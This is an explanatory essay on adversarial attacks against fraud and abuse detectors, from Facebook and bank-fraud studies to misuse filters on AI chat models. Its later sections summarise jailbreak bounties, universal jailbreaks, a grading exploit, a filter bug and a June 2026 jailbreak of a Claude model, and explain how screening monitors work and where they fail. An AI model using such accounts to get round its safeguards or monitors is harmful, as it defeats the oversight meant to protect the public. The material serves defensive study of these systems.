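A model that is wrong this often is unfit for banning people, but it can still compare two checks if it makes similar mistakes in both groups. The comparison would be misleading if a new check let through only the fake accounts that behaved most like real people. Facebook guards against this with the human labels in the last step. It ran more than 120 experiments in less than a year with about 20,000 human labels, and estimated that it would otherwise have needed another 50,000.

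### Why a successful trial may not last

Even a well-measured experiment can overstate how well a defence will work. Xu and colleagues explain that if Facebook tries a new defence on a small share of accounts, attackers lose too little to bother changing their methods. The defence looks effective until Facebook extends it to everybody and attackers adapt. This is one reason to employ a red team, which can look for a way around a defence before real attackers have an incentive to.

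Kozlov and colleagues deal with the problem by continuing to measure after launch. Facebook gives nearly everybody the new check but keeps a small group on the old one, so attackers have a reason to adapt and Facebook can still compare the two. Using this method, which they call backtesting, they found three cases in which attackers had learned to get past a new check. Facebook then looked for the cause and fixed it. The paper doesn't name the checks or report how long the adaptation took.

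Facebook also tested its detection models by sometimes delaying action against a random sample of flagged accounts to see whether they went on to commit abuse. This gave it trustworthy labels, much as approving some payments at random does for some companies, but it exposed other users to abuse in the meantime. Xu and colleagues write that Facebook therefore didn't do this for every type of abuse.

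### Mistakes that users can't see

The secrecy that slows attackers down also harms honest users. If Facebook wrongly suspects someone of phishing and hides her messages, she may think her friends are ignoring her. She can't appeal a decision she doesn't know about, so Facebook also loses the false-positive label that a successful appeal would provide.

Users whose accounts Facebook openly restricts are better off. Xu and colleagues say that people flagged by their model can complete a check or ask for a human review. But they admit that the model's decisions are hard to interpret, so even an engineer may struggle to explain why it flagged a particular person.

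Outsiders can't check most of these results. Facebook employees wrote all three papers, using private data and labels from Facebook's own reviewers. The company has a good reason to keep its features and thresholds secret, since attackers would read them, but the secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether the defences still work.

Most of the figures that Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes are counts of removals. Meta (2026) reported that it removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. It also removed 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams and 159 million scam ads in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Such counts could rise because detection has improved, criminals have opened more accounts or criminals are replacing the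 accounts they lost. These counts don't measure how many abusive accounts remain or how many honest users Meta removed by mistake.

### How much fraud to tolerate

A company also has to decide what to do with its model's scores. In 2025 Reuters published two investigations based on internal Meta documents, both reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. At that threshold the odds of fraud are 19 to 1. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, the threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one.

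As a third option, Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to win its ad auctions, so that they would make less money and reach fewer people. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. This limit included revenue from legitimate ads that Meta blocked by mistake. Meta had internally estimated that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. If the team had already reached its limit, it could not have removed more fraud even with a model that detected more.

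Stone said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta made little use of user reports about fraud, even though Stein and colleagues had named user feedback as one of Facebook's two advantages over attackers. By 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

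Reuters describes the case of a recruiter for the Canadian air force who lost control of her Facebook account in October 2024. The hijacker then used it to advertise a cryptocurrency scam. She reported the account repeatedly and asked her friends to do the same. About a month later, a former colleague told her that he had lost C$40,000. By her estimate, Meta had received more than 100 reports by the time it took the account offline, and at least four more of her military colleagues had lost money. Meta declined to comment on the case. The 2011 phishing campaign lasted less than a day, but it was much easier to detect automatically because it sent thousands of messages an hour.

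Enforcement decisions can also cause changes that look like adversarial drift. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped some of its other measures, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Because Meta had relaxed its enforcement, the rise doesn't show that scammers had learned to beat its models. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

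Unlike British banks, Meta doesn't have to refund the victims of these scams, but regulators can make it more expensive for Meta to tolerate them. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that posted such ads in large numbers. The Commission suggested that Meta verify advertisers' identities, which would make new accounts more expensive to obtain. However, Meta's own consultants had warned that Chinese advertisers were using AI to forge identity documents.

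Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, which are not final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, the maximum would be at least $12 billion. According to a Meta document from November 2024, the revenue from its legally riskiest scam ads, $3.5 billion every six months, would almost certainly exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement.

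## Attacking one's own fraud detector

A company can attack its own fraud detection model and retrain it on whatever gets through. This lets it learn about new kinds of fraud without waiting for victims to lose money. It also doesn't have to wait for disputes or investigators to label the examples, because it created the fraud itself. Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano tested this approach on bank transfers by building a simulated thief and then a defence against it.

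### A thief with a model of his own

Many methods for fooling learned models come from image recognition, where an attacker can alter any pixel. A thief trying to fool a bank's fraud detector has less freedom. Carminati, Santini and colleagues explain in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020) that a bank compares each transfer with the customer's history, using features such as her average payment over the past month. A thief who has taken over her account can choose the amount and time of a transfer but can't change her past payments, so a set of features that would fool the model may not match any transfer he could make.

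Carminati and colleagues therefore modelled a thief who trains a substitute for the bank's model on old transfers and submits only new transfers that the substitute does not flag. They assumed that he already controlled the victims' accounts, through phishing or malware, and could see at least a month of past transfers.

The data came from a large banking group and included 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. It contained no known fraud, so the researchers worked with banking experts to add artificial fraud, about 1% of the total. They trained six detectors on the first four months and attacked them in the fifth. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, roughly as many as the researchers thought a bank's staff could check.

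In the costliest scenario, the thief tried to take five payments of €15,000 from each of 320 customers, €24 million in all. The table shows how much he got, depending on what he knew:

| Detector | Only older data from the same bank | The detector's training data | Older data and the detector's features | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €8.1m | €6.3m | €8.3m | €7.7m |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €11.8m | €8.7m | €11.8m | €6.6m |
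| The bank's own system | €11.7m | €9.5m | – | €5.3m |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | €13.4m | €10.5m | €14.1m | €17.6m |
| Neural network | €14.0m | €11.6m | €14.6m | €18.2m |
| Logistic regression | €16.2m | €13.8m | €16.4m | €23.2m |

Partial knowledge hardly helped the thief. He even stole less with the detector's own training data than with older data, partly because his stand-in for the detector approved 60% of the planned transfers instead of 70%. With full knowledge, he escaped detection completely. But against three of the detectors he stole less than the least informed thief, because he held back every transfer that the bank would have caught. Carminati and colleagues treat the full-knowledge loss as an upper limit, but it evidently isn't one for those three detectors.

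The choice of detector mattered more. Random forest caught the least informed thief in 68% of his attacks on individual customers, while logistic regression caught him in only 5%. Logistic regression was already weak against ordinary artificial fraud, catching just 46% of it, compared with 96% for random forest. The bank's own system caught 11.5%, but the researchers kept the bank's settings for it and tuned the others to the data.

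The euro amounts are useful mainly for comparing detectors, because the researchers chose the size of the transfers and the number of victims. The researchers doubt that many criminals could carry out the attack. A thief would need transaction data that banks guard carefully, and would run a high risk of prosecution if the bank used a good detector.

### Missed fraud as training data

Many banks retrain their models on recent payments, including fraud that they missed and recorded as legitimate. A thief might exploit this, without altering any labels, by starting with small thefts and gradually increasing them. Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested this form of poisoning in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023).

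The simulated thief attacked 30 customers over two months, while the detectors retrained every one or two weeks. If a detector flagged one of his transfers, he lost access to that customer's account. With no knowledge of the detector, he stole between €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the detector and on how quickly he raised the amounts. With partial knowledge, he stole between €51,000 and €388,000. With full knowledge, no detector caught him, and he stole between €213,000 and €1.03 million.

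Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference overall, but when the detector was the neural network, it nearly doubled the losses to a thief with full knowledge. More frequent retraining can't correct a model if the thief's transfers are labeled as honest in the new data.

The study doesn't show how much of the loss came from poisoning, because it included no detector that was never retrained. Even without retraining, each missed theft changes the customer's recorded habits, so a larger transfer looks less unusual the next time. The thief might therefore have stolen almost as much without poisoning the model.

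### Training on invented fraud

In the defence used by Paladini and colleagues, the bank generates its own examples of fraud. It takes real, legitimate transfers and keeps their amounts and times, but changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection. The altered transfers resemble thefts by someone who has copied the customer's habits but is sending the money to himself. The bank scores them with its current model, labels as fraud those the model fails to flag, puts them in the training data in place of the originals and retrains the model. It repeats this at every scheduled retraining.

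The table shows the average amount stolen from the 30 customers across the thief's three strategies:

| Detector | Thief knows nothing: before | After | Thief knows everything: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
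| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |

The defence worked mainly by catching the thief's first attempt on each customer, and it was less effective once a transfer had gone through. It did little for the system that combined a random forest with an anomaly detector, and that system's losses rose by 32% against one strategy.

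Two existing defences brought no consistent benefit. One looks for outliers in the training data, but the thief designs his transfers to look normal. The other, adversarial training, comes from image recognition and trains a model on inputs with small calculated changes, which apparently had little in common with what the thief did. Invented fraud therefore seems to help only if it resembles the real attack, and here the same researchers designed both the invented fraud and the attack. They left tests against a thief who adapts to the defence for future work.

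The defence also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. Even before the defence was added, the detector with the fewest false positives wrongly flagged 4.4% of legitimate transfers, more than four times as many as the staff in the 2020 study could have checked. A bank would have to set a stricter threshold for flagging transfers, and the defence might then prevent less theft.

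### Repeating the attack until nothing new appears

A thief can look for gaps in the retrained model too, so the defender may have to attack it again. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) turned this into a general procedure in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. For each malicious case in that data, work out how an attacker would change it to get past the current model. If no change is worth the cost, he leaves it alone.
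3. Add each new version to the training data, labelled as malicious, and keep all the earlier ones.
4. Train again and return to step 2. Stop when step 2 produces nothing new.

Lowd and Meek's retraining test with padded spam was roughly one round of this loop. Keeping the earlier versions prevents the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, where the filter forgot one group of innocent words as it learned another. The loop must end if the attacker has a finite number of possible changes. In the experiments, it ended after 5 to 20 rounds.

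To state what the loop guarantees, write O(β, x) for the version that an attacker would send instead of x when the model has parameters β. The adversarial loss is the model's loss once every attacker has responded:

L_adv(β) = Σ loss(β, x) over legitimate cases + Σ loss(β, O(β, x)) over malicious cases

The proof by Li and colleagues shows that for the final model

L_adv(β) ≤ L_train(β)

where L_train is the loss on the enlarged training data. (Both sides also contain the same penalty for large weights.) The reason is simple. When the loop stops, the data already contains every attacker's best response to the final model, so the training loss includes the loss from those responses. The other added cases can only increase it. For example, if the final model makes 40 errors on the enlarged data, it would make at most 40 on the original cases after every attacker had responded.

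This guarantee covers only the training cases, and only attackers who behave as O predicts. If a real spammer finds a better disguise, the model may never have trained on anything like it. The limit may also be too high to be much use, since a model that makes 4,000 errors on the enlarged data also satisfies it. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender removes some of the added cases or gives them less weight to restore the original balance between malicious and legitimate examples.

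Finding an attacker's best response can take too much computing, so Li and colleagues search approximately, changing one feature at a time from several random starting points. The guarantee then holds only with high probability and must allow for better disguises that the search missed.

They tested the loop on emails from Enron. With 30 features, it did nearly as well as an earlier method that computed the best defence directly, and it ran much faster. The earlier method could handle only 10 to 30 features. With 2,000 features, the loop's retrained filters stayed accurate however easily the simulated spammer could change his messages, while ordinary filters did much worse when changes were easy. The loop still worked in tests where the defender had misjudged how hard it was for the spammer to change his messages.

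In a similar test on images of handwritten digits, retraining didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on unaltered cases. This is better than the Milan group's result, perhaps because a disguised digit still differs from a genuine one, whereas the invented bank fraud had the same amounts and times as real customers' transfers.

### Whether real attackers resemble simulated ones

Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. They were much less successful than the computed attacks, and the researchers concluded that the danger in many settings is probably smaller than automated attacks suggest. But when the researchers replaced the computed attacks in the retraining loop with a model of how people had behaved, the retrained filter caught more of the emails that people had written. The test used only ten emails, but the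 result suggests that a defender can benefit from imitating ordinary attackers as well as perfect ones.

Many simulated attacks use gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would affect the model's score. To compute them exactly, an attacker needs access to the model's internals. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real attacks that used gradients and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing website detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the model's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

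The sample includes only pages that the model was unsure about so, much like a bank's queue of alerts, it would leave out an attack good enough for the model to confidently label it legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeat the group's conclusion for software that detects network break-ins, but they cite the group's work rather than new cases.

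Real attackers also face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past every layer, and the first ones block large-scale activity, including repeated test messages. In bank fraud, an investigator may be one of the layers. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, therefore also considered whether a disguised payment would look normal to a person.

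Researchers often measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of test queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's method, even though it took more queries. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

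Simulated attacks can still be useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would search in much the same way, but by trying random changes and keeping the best, so gradients would only make the search more efficient. The Milan group's simulated thief doesn't use gradients but copies his victims' habits, much as black-market tutorials teach card thieves to do. His least realistic advantage is probably the bank data he uses to train his stand-in model.

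### Machine-made fraud for testing

In the Milan studies, people wrote the rules that the thief followed. A learning program might find methods that its designers didn't think of. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built such a program for card fraud in *FRAUD-RLA*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The simulated fraudster has limited knowledge of the detector and tries to maximize its reward over time. Lunghi's thesis, which includes this work, presents the program as a way to assess detectors and as a warning about similar attacks.

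A bank can run such a program against a copy of its model without harming anyone, but it has to choose the reward carefully. If the reward counted successful payments regardless of their value, the program might learn to make thousands of purchases too small to interest a thief. The program may also need far more attempts than a real criminal could make, since he risks losing a stolen card each time a payment fails.

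The thesis also describes two methods that use a model of how fraudsters behave to generate extra examples of fraud for training. In tests, they performed about as well as existing ways of adding examples of a rare class. Modelling the fraudster might help more against fraudsters who change their methods.

An email provider could use a language model to rewrite old spam, as Josten and Weis did, and add the messages that get past its filter to the next training set. The filter might then learn to recognise machine-written text instead of spam. Many honest people now write emails with the help of a language model, so the provider should also add legitimate machine-written mail. Training on made-up examples of bank fraud carries a similar risk, because a detector may learn some quirk of the program that generated them.

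### Red teams and decoys

Facebook employs a red team of its own security experts. Greene, a security manager at the company, explained in *Designing Security for Billions* (2019) that the team stages attacks without warning to see whether other employees can detect and investigate them. Surprise matters because real attackers choose when to attack. Facebook's *my first year fighting spam* (2012) reports that spam attacks usually began on a Friday night and were well under way by Saturday morning, so an exercise announced for a Tuesday would reveal little about how the company responds at a weekend.

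After an exercise, the red team and other departments, including legal and communications, work through how they would respond to a similar incident. In separate sessions, Facebook employees imagine how people could misuse its products, and the company uses the results to improve its programming tools. By 2019 it had paid more than $7.5 million to outside researchers who reported flaws. Greene's account is mainly about security flaws in software, which engineers can often fix for good. A gap in a fraud model is harder to close, because a change that blocks the fraud may also block honest customers.

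Decoys let a defender collect real attacks without waiting for a victim. The addresses behind the Spam Archive are a simple example. Almost all the mail they receive is spam, so no one needs to label it. A bank could plant the details of a card that no customer holds and treat any attempt to use it as fraud.

A decoy account on a social network gives less certain labels, since honest people also send friend requests to strangers. It would also miss some attacks. The 2011 phishing campaign on Facebook spread from friend to friend, so it would not have reached a decoy without real friends.

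Once a red team or a decoy reveals a new method, the bank can write a rule against it the same day and add the examples to the next training set. It should also keep some examples out of training to test the new model. Suppose a red team finds 50 payments that get through, all based on the same trick. If the bank trains on 40 and tests on the other 10, a good result shows only that the model has learned that trick. To find out whether retraining also helps against unfamiliar methods, the bank would have to leave every example of at least one method out of the training data.

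## Misuse filters on AI chat models

A company that runs an AI chat model faces much the same problem as an email provider. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get an answer anyway. Some companies therefore add detection models that screen requests and answers. They also run their own attacks against these detection models and retrain them on the attacks that get through.

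### A filter trained on written rules

Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, built such a filter to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained it on machine-written examples:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, it permits explanations of high-school topics and restricts help with obtaining controlled chemicals.
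2. A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, and answers to them.
3. Other programs translated and reworded these examples, applied known jailbreaks to them and invented new attacks.
4. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results, along with ordinary harmless text. One screens the request. The other scores the answer while the chat model is writing it, and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold.

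When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for a real attack. Like the Milan group's invented bank fraud, these examples presumably help only if real attacks resemble them.

### Paying people to break it

Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. The researchers reasoned that building a weapon takes many steps, so an amateur would need reliable answers to many questions. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants knew the general design of the system and tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

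The participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours of work. Nine answered more than six questions, but none answered all ten. Many of the best reports had exploited the automated grading more than the filter, so some of the answers that counted were probably of little use to a criminal. One report seemed to have succeeded completely, but the cause was a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, so a better classifier would not have helped.

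This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. The new version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of types not included in its training data. Without the classifiers, Claude blocked 14%. The filter refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

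The refusal figure is based on about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. A similar filter for the wider range of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The 95% figure comes from a less demanding test than the bounty, because the researchers prepared the attacks in advance and nobody adapted them to the new filter.

### Cheaper screening

Further testing revealed weaknesses, as Sharma and colleagues had expected. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report four universal jailbreaks against a filter of the same design, which took testers an average of 27 hours each. The classifier that screened answers did not see the requests. Its replacement read both together, which made the filter harder to beat but increased the computation required by half.

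The researchers then reduced the cost by screening in two stages. In the latest version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that works on numbers the chat model has to compute anyway as it writes. The probe therefore costs almost nothing. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. A false alarm at this stage only leads to a second look, so the probe's threshold can be low. For the exchanges it sends on, the system combines the two scores:

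final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

The combination did better than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| Version | Relative computing cost | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers screened separately | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
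| Requests and answers read together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few serious weaknesses in any version. If the latest version were exactly as easy to break as the first, 198,000 queries would turn up three or four serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The questions, the payments and the chat models behind the filters also changed between tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the first two-stage version, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

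### Retraining on a single example

Studies have generally found that attackers who adapt to a particular defence can get past it, even if it did well in earlier tests. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how well a company could block a new kind of attack after seeing it only a few times.

The researchers tested six known types of jailbreak against three chat models, each behind a filter that screened requests. In the main test, the defender saw one successful example of each type. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, applied to other harmful requests. The researchers retrained the filter on these imitations and on harmless requests, and they set its threshold so that it would refuse as many harmless requests as before.

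The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for variants that the filter had never seen. When the filter learned from the original examples alone, an average of 12% of all these attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it also learned from the imitations. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules, a little like SpamAssassin's. These worked well against new attacks of the same types but noticeably worse against the variants.

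This is stronger evidence for retraining than Lowd and Meek's test with padded spam, where the new padding came from the same word list as the old. But Peng and colleagues chose the variants beforehand, so they did not search the retrained filter for gaps, and they warn that attackers who knew the method might find some. They also took the harmless requests for retraining from the same collection as those used to count refusals, so the filter would probably refuse more harmless requests in practice than it did in the test.

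### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026 Anthropic had to publicly retrain a misuse filter for Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, which it had released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The system sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users whose requests were wrongly flagged usually got a poorer answer instead of none.

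Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code for exploiting one. The US government imposed export controls, which forced Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

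The 99% applies to an attack Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of performance against the next one. The company also started a bounty programme for new cybersecurity jailbreaks.

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work that the filter blocked as a precaution. The company calls this band of harmless but blocked requests the "safety margin". Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and can adjust how far the filter extends into the harmless ones. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may gain little of value, but the filter also blocks more requests from honest programmers.

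### When one miss could be a disaster

A spam filter can miss a few messages every day and still be useful, but a chat model that gives effective help with a biological weapon even once could contribute to many deaths. Its misuse filter should therefore block at a far lower probability of malice than a spam filter does. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being malicious, even though nearly all the requests just above that level come from honest people. Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers implied the opposite, that a wrongful ban was worse than a miss.

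Anthropic reasoned similarly about biology, knowing that Fable 5's filter would frustrate legitimate biologists but judging that misuse could be catastrophic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

A researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question in the same words, so no threshold can solve this problem for virologists, and the company needs to know who is asking. Anthropic therefore offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to approved organisations. In June, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers had access to Mythos. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research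 could apply through verification programmes, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

An approved identity is much harder to fake than an innocent-sounding request. But criminals can also steal access, as they did when they tricked travel agents into revealing their logins. An employee of an approved organisation could misuse the model too.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training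 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision.

An AI company can hold back a model while it improves its filters, whereas an email provider has to keep delivering mail. The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect its current filters to be good enough for more capable models, despite low refusal rates and few weaknesses in its published tests.

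### Why one miss may not be enough

Getting past one filter doesn't necessarily give an attacker what he wants. Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer of defence contributed, using a sample of the prompts from their bounty programme:

| Defence | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and a filter on requests | 2% |
| Safety training and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

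The low figure in the first row suggests that many of these prompts lost their harmful meaning as participants reworded them. The attackers also didn't adapt to each combination separately, so the table doesn't show how well each would resist people determined to break it.

Building a weapon also requires many correct steps. Sharma and colleagues suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that treating the steps as independent and equally hard is a simplification. A jailbreak that works for one step may well work for the next, and an attacker can try again when it fails.

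Jailbreaks can also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74% correctly when they asked normally, but only 49% with one type of jailbreak and 32% with another. An amateur may not be able to tell which answers are wrong, and still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the answers.

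Much misuse of chat models resembles ordinary spam. If a scammer gets one fraudulent email written, the harm is limited, and the company can retrain its filter before he has written thousands. Peng and colleagues recommend this kind of rapid response mainly where each failure does little harm. They consider it inadequate on its own if a single answer could directly cause a disaster.

### Labels that may never arrive

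Some misuse of chat models never gets a label, because no one reports it. Cardholders usually dispute fraudulent payments eventually, but a person who gets dangerous instructions from a chat model has no reason to report it. If he later harms someone, the victim may never learn that a chat model was involved.

Unlike a bank, a chat company can examine the full text of a request and its answer, so it can often label an exchange as dangerous without waiting to see what the user does. The text is not enough to settle harder cases, where the same answer would be harmless in a laboratory but dangerous elsewhere.

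*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produces such labels. After each response, the system asks Claude whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This requires little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

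Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. At these rates, the system would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so about 7% of its alerts would be correct. That would be a poor basis for automatic bans, but it could give reviewers a much shorter list to check. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

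The 78% only measures agreement with another classifier, so if both overlook a new kind of misuse, it doesn't count as a miss. Similarly, a bank's investigators never label the fraud that its model fails to flag. Claude is also judging a conversation in which somebody may just have deceived it. Bounties and outside researchers can find some of what these methods overlook, but only through attacks that the testers think of.

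Companies' reports of the misuse they have caught likewise can't show how many people remain undetected. Zhang and colleagues cite a campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. They also cite the company's September 2026 threat report, which found that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. These reports do show that determined people get past the filters, at least for a time.

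### What a blocked user learns

Chat users can test a filter as easily as spammers can. Users can see when Fable 5 has blocked a request, whereas Facebook could hide a suspected phisher's messages without telling him. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for developing advanced language models. After complaints, it apologised and made them visible, according to Fortune (2026).

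Testing still carries a risk for attackers, because every blocked request leaves a record on their account. The company can look for users who repeatedly rephrase dangerous questions and ban them. As on Facebook, a banned user may open another account, so bans are more effective if opening one requires proof of identity. A ban does little against someone who needed only one answer and got it before being banned.

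### Models that nobody can recall

All these defences require the company to run the model itself. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the filter. The company sees no requests to those copies, so it has nothing to label and no accounts to ban. It also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who plans to misuse a chat model has no reason to install a misuse filter, unlike an organisation that installs SpamAssassin to protect itself from spam.

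People blocked by one company's filter can also switch to a published model. This is a form of displacement, as when card thieves turned to small travel agencies without fraud detection. How much the filter still achieves depends on how much less capable the published models are in the dangerous field. If they are equally capable, the filter mainly inconveniences the attacker, who has to switch models.

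A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. Sharma and colleagues note that attempts to make a trained model forget something often fail to erase it completely. The developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Sharma and colleagues consider this less flexible than a filter because it can't easily adapt to new threats. That matters less for a published model, because the developer couldn't force anyone to install an updated filter either.
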